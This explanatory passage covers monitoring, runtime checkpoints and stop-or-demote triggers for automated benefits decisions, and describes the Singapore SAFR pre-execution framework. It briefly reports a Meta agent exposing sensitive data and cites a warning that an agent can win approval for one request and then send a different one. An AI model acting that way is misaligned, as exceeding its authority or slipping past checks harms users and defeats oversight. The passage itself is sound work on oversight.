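| Recorded incomes by employer and document format | A format that step 1 misreads | Scattered errors |
| Appeals and complaints | Errors that claimants notice | Overpayments, and errors that the letter gives no way to recognise |
| Reversals on appeal, with reasons | The step that went wrong | Errors affecting people who never appeal |
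| Payments and refusals by group | A rule that fails for students or part-time workers | Groups that the office doesn't record |
| Total paid each day | Very large faults | Small errors, and errors that cancel out |
| Completed runs, error messages, average confidence | Breakdowns | Wrong but plausible values |

Yorke's results show that a total can stay stable while the decisions behind it change. The same five topics were the most common under all eight setups, although 24.3% of the questions received different labels. A breakdown by topic revealed errors that the overall accuracy of around 70% hid. For the 60 questions that human coders had filed under public lands, the setups chose a different topic in 440 of 480 labels, or 92%.

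The reasons for reversals can be just as informative. In Michigan's interim figures, most reversals came from averaged wages, which pointed to the faulty step. But appeals arrive late, and people who lack the time, confidence or information to appeal don't appear in the figures. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that decisions are right.

A difference between groups is a reason to audit, but it doesn't prove an error, because students and full-time workers have different incomes. Monitoring for changes also misses errors that were present from the start. If step 1 has misread fortnightly payslips since the office installed it, the wrong figures look normal. To catch such errors, the office needs an outside comparison, such as the results of the old manual process or a source-forward audit.

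### Checks before an action takes effect

Audits and totals usually find errors after the harm has begun. Tech Policy Press reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Partnership on AI therefore calls for real-time failure detection, in which automated monitoring follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or alerts a person.

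The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such checks with banks and technology firms in July 2026. The paper is called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It responds to agents that act faster than people can practically oversee, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Fintech News Singapore describes four parts:

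- *Agent identity* establishes which agent is asking.
- A *controls repository* holds the institution's rules.
- A *disposition engine* applies the rules to the proposed action.
- An *audit log* records the action, the rules and the result in a form that makes later tampering evident.

The disposition engine can let the action run, reject it, send it to a person, or let it run but flag it for monitoring. A bank can therefore assign each action to a tier when the agent proposes it, based on the amount and the circumstances. The bank can build the check into the agent or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems.

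Firms including Mastercard, Visa and OCBC have applied the framework to uses such as payments and wealth management. Neither Xinhua nor Fintech News Singapore reports how many wrong actions the checks stopped. The paper has no legal force, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor indicates what future rules will require.

Checks like these are good at stopping an agent that exceeds its authority but much weaker against an upstream error, because a wrong action can be fully authorised. The benefits system is allowed to pay €50 a week, the amount is below any sensible limit, and the request has the right format. Wang and colleagues list "valid but wrong calls" as the risk that remains after format checks, and hazards that no rule covers as one that remains after policy checks.

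The office can make the checkpoint more useful by giving it rules about evidence as well as authority. The software could hold a payment if the pay period has no source or the recorded income conflicts with the claim form. It should also confirm that the payment it releases is the one it checked. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can get approval for one request and then send a slightly different one.

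### When to stop or demote a system

An office should decide what would make it stop or demote a system before it has a reason to defend that system. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them under specified risk conditions, but an office needs more specific triggers. For the benefits workflow, they might be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| An audit finds a misread document format | Hold all claims with that format and recheck the finished ones |
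| The upper limit on the audited error rate exceeds the agreed maximum | Move the decision to the supervised tier |
| Average recorded income for one employer jumps | Hold that employer's claims until somebody has read the payslips |
| Escalated cases wait longer than the agreed time | Accept fewer cases or add reviewers |
| The pre-execution check or the log fails | Stop new decisions |
| The model, prompt, tools or forms change | Repeat the tests before relying on the old results |

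The last row follows a principle in *READY or Not*, where Chatrath and colleagues treat a qualification as a claim about one version of a system doing one kind of work for one population. If the office changes only its reliability target, it can recalculate from the existing records, but it must rerun the tests if it changes the model or begins serving a different group of claimants. The paper doesn't settle how to monitor a system after launch or when a gradual change should trigger a new test.

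The smaller the audit, the more harm occurs before a trigger takes effect. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a day, a new fault affects 2% of them, and auditors check 10 random claims a day. If they catch every error they see, they will need five days on average to find the first one, and by then about 100 claimants will have received wrong letters. If they catch only 40%, they will need 12 or 13 days, and about 250 claimants will have received wrong letters. An office that finds this unacceptable has to audit more claims, detect errors better, or keep the decision in a stricter tier.

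Payments should continue if the system is stopped. The office could keep existing payments at the last amount somebody verified, hold any cuts, and have staff handle urgent new claims. Demotion also needs staff. At 7.5 minutes per claim, moving 1,000 claims a day to the supervised tier would take 125 hours of work each day, or about 16 full-time caseworkers, who would also need the payslips.
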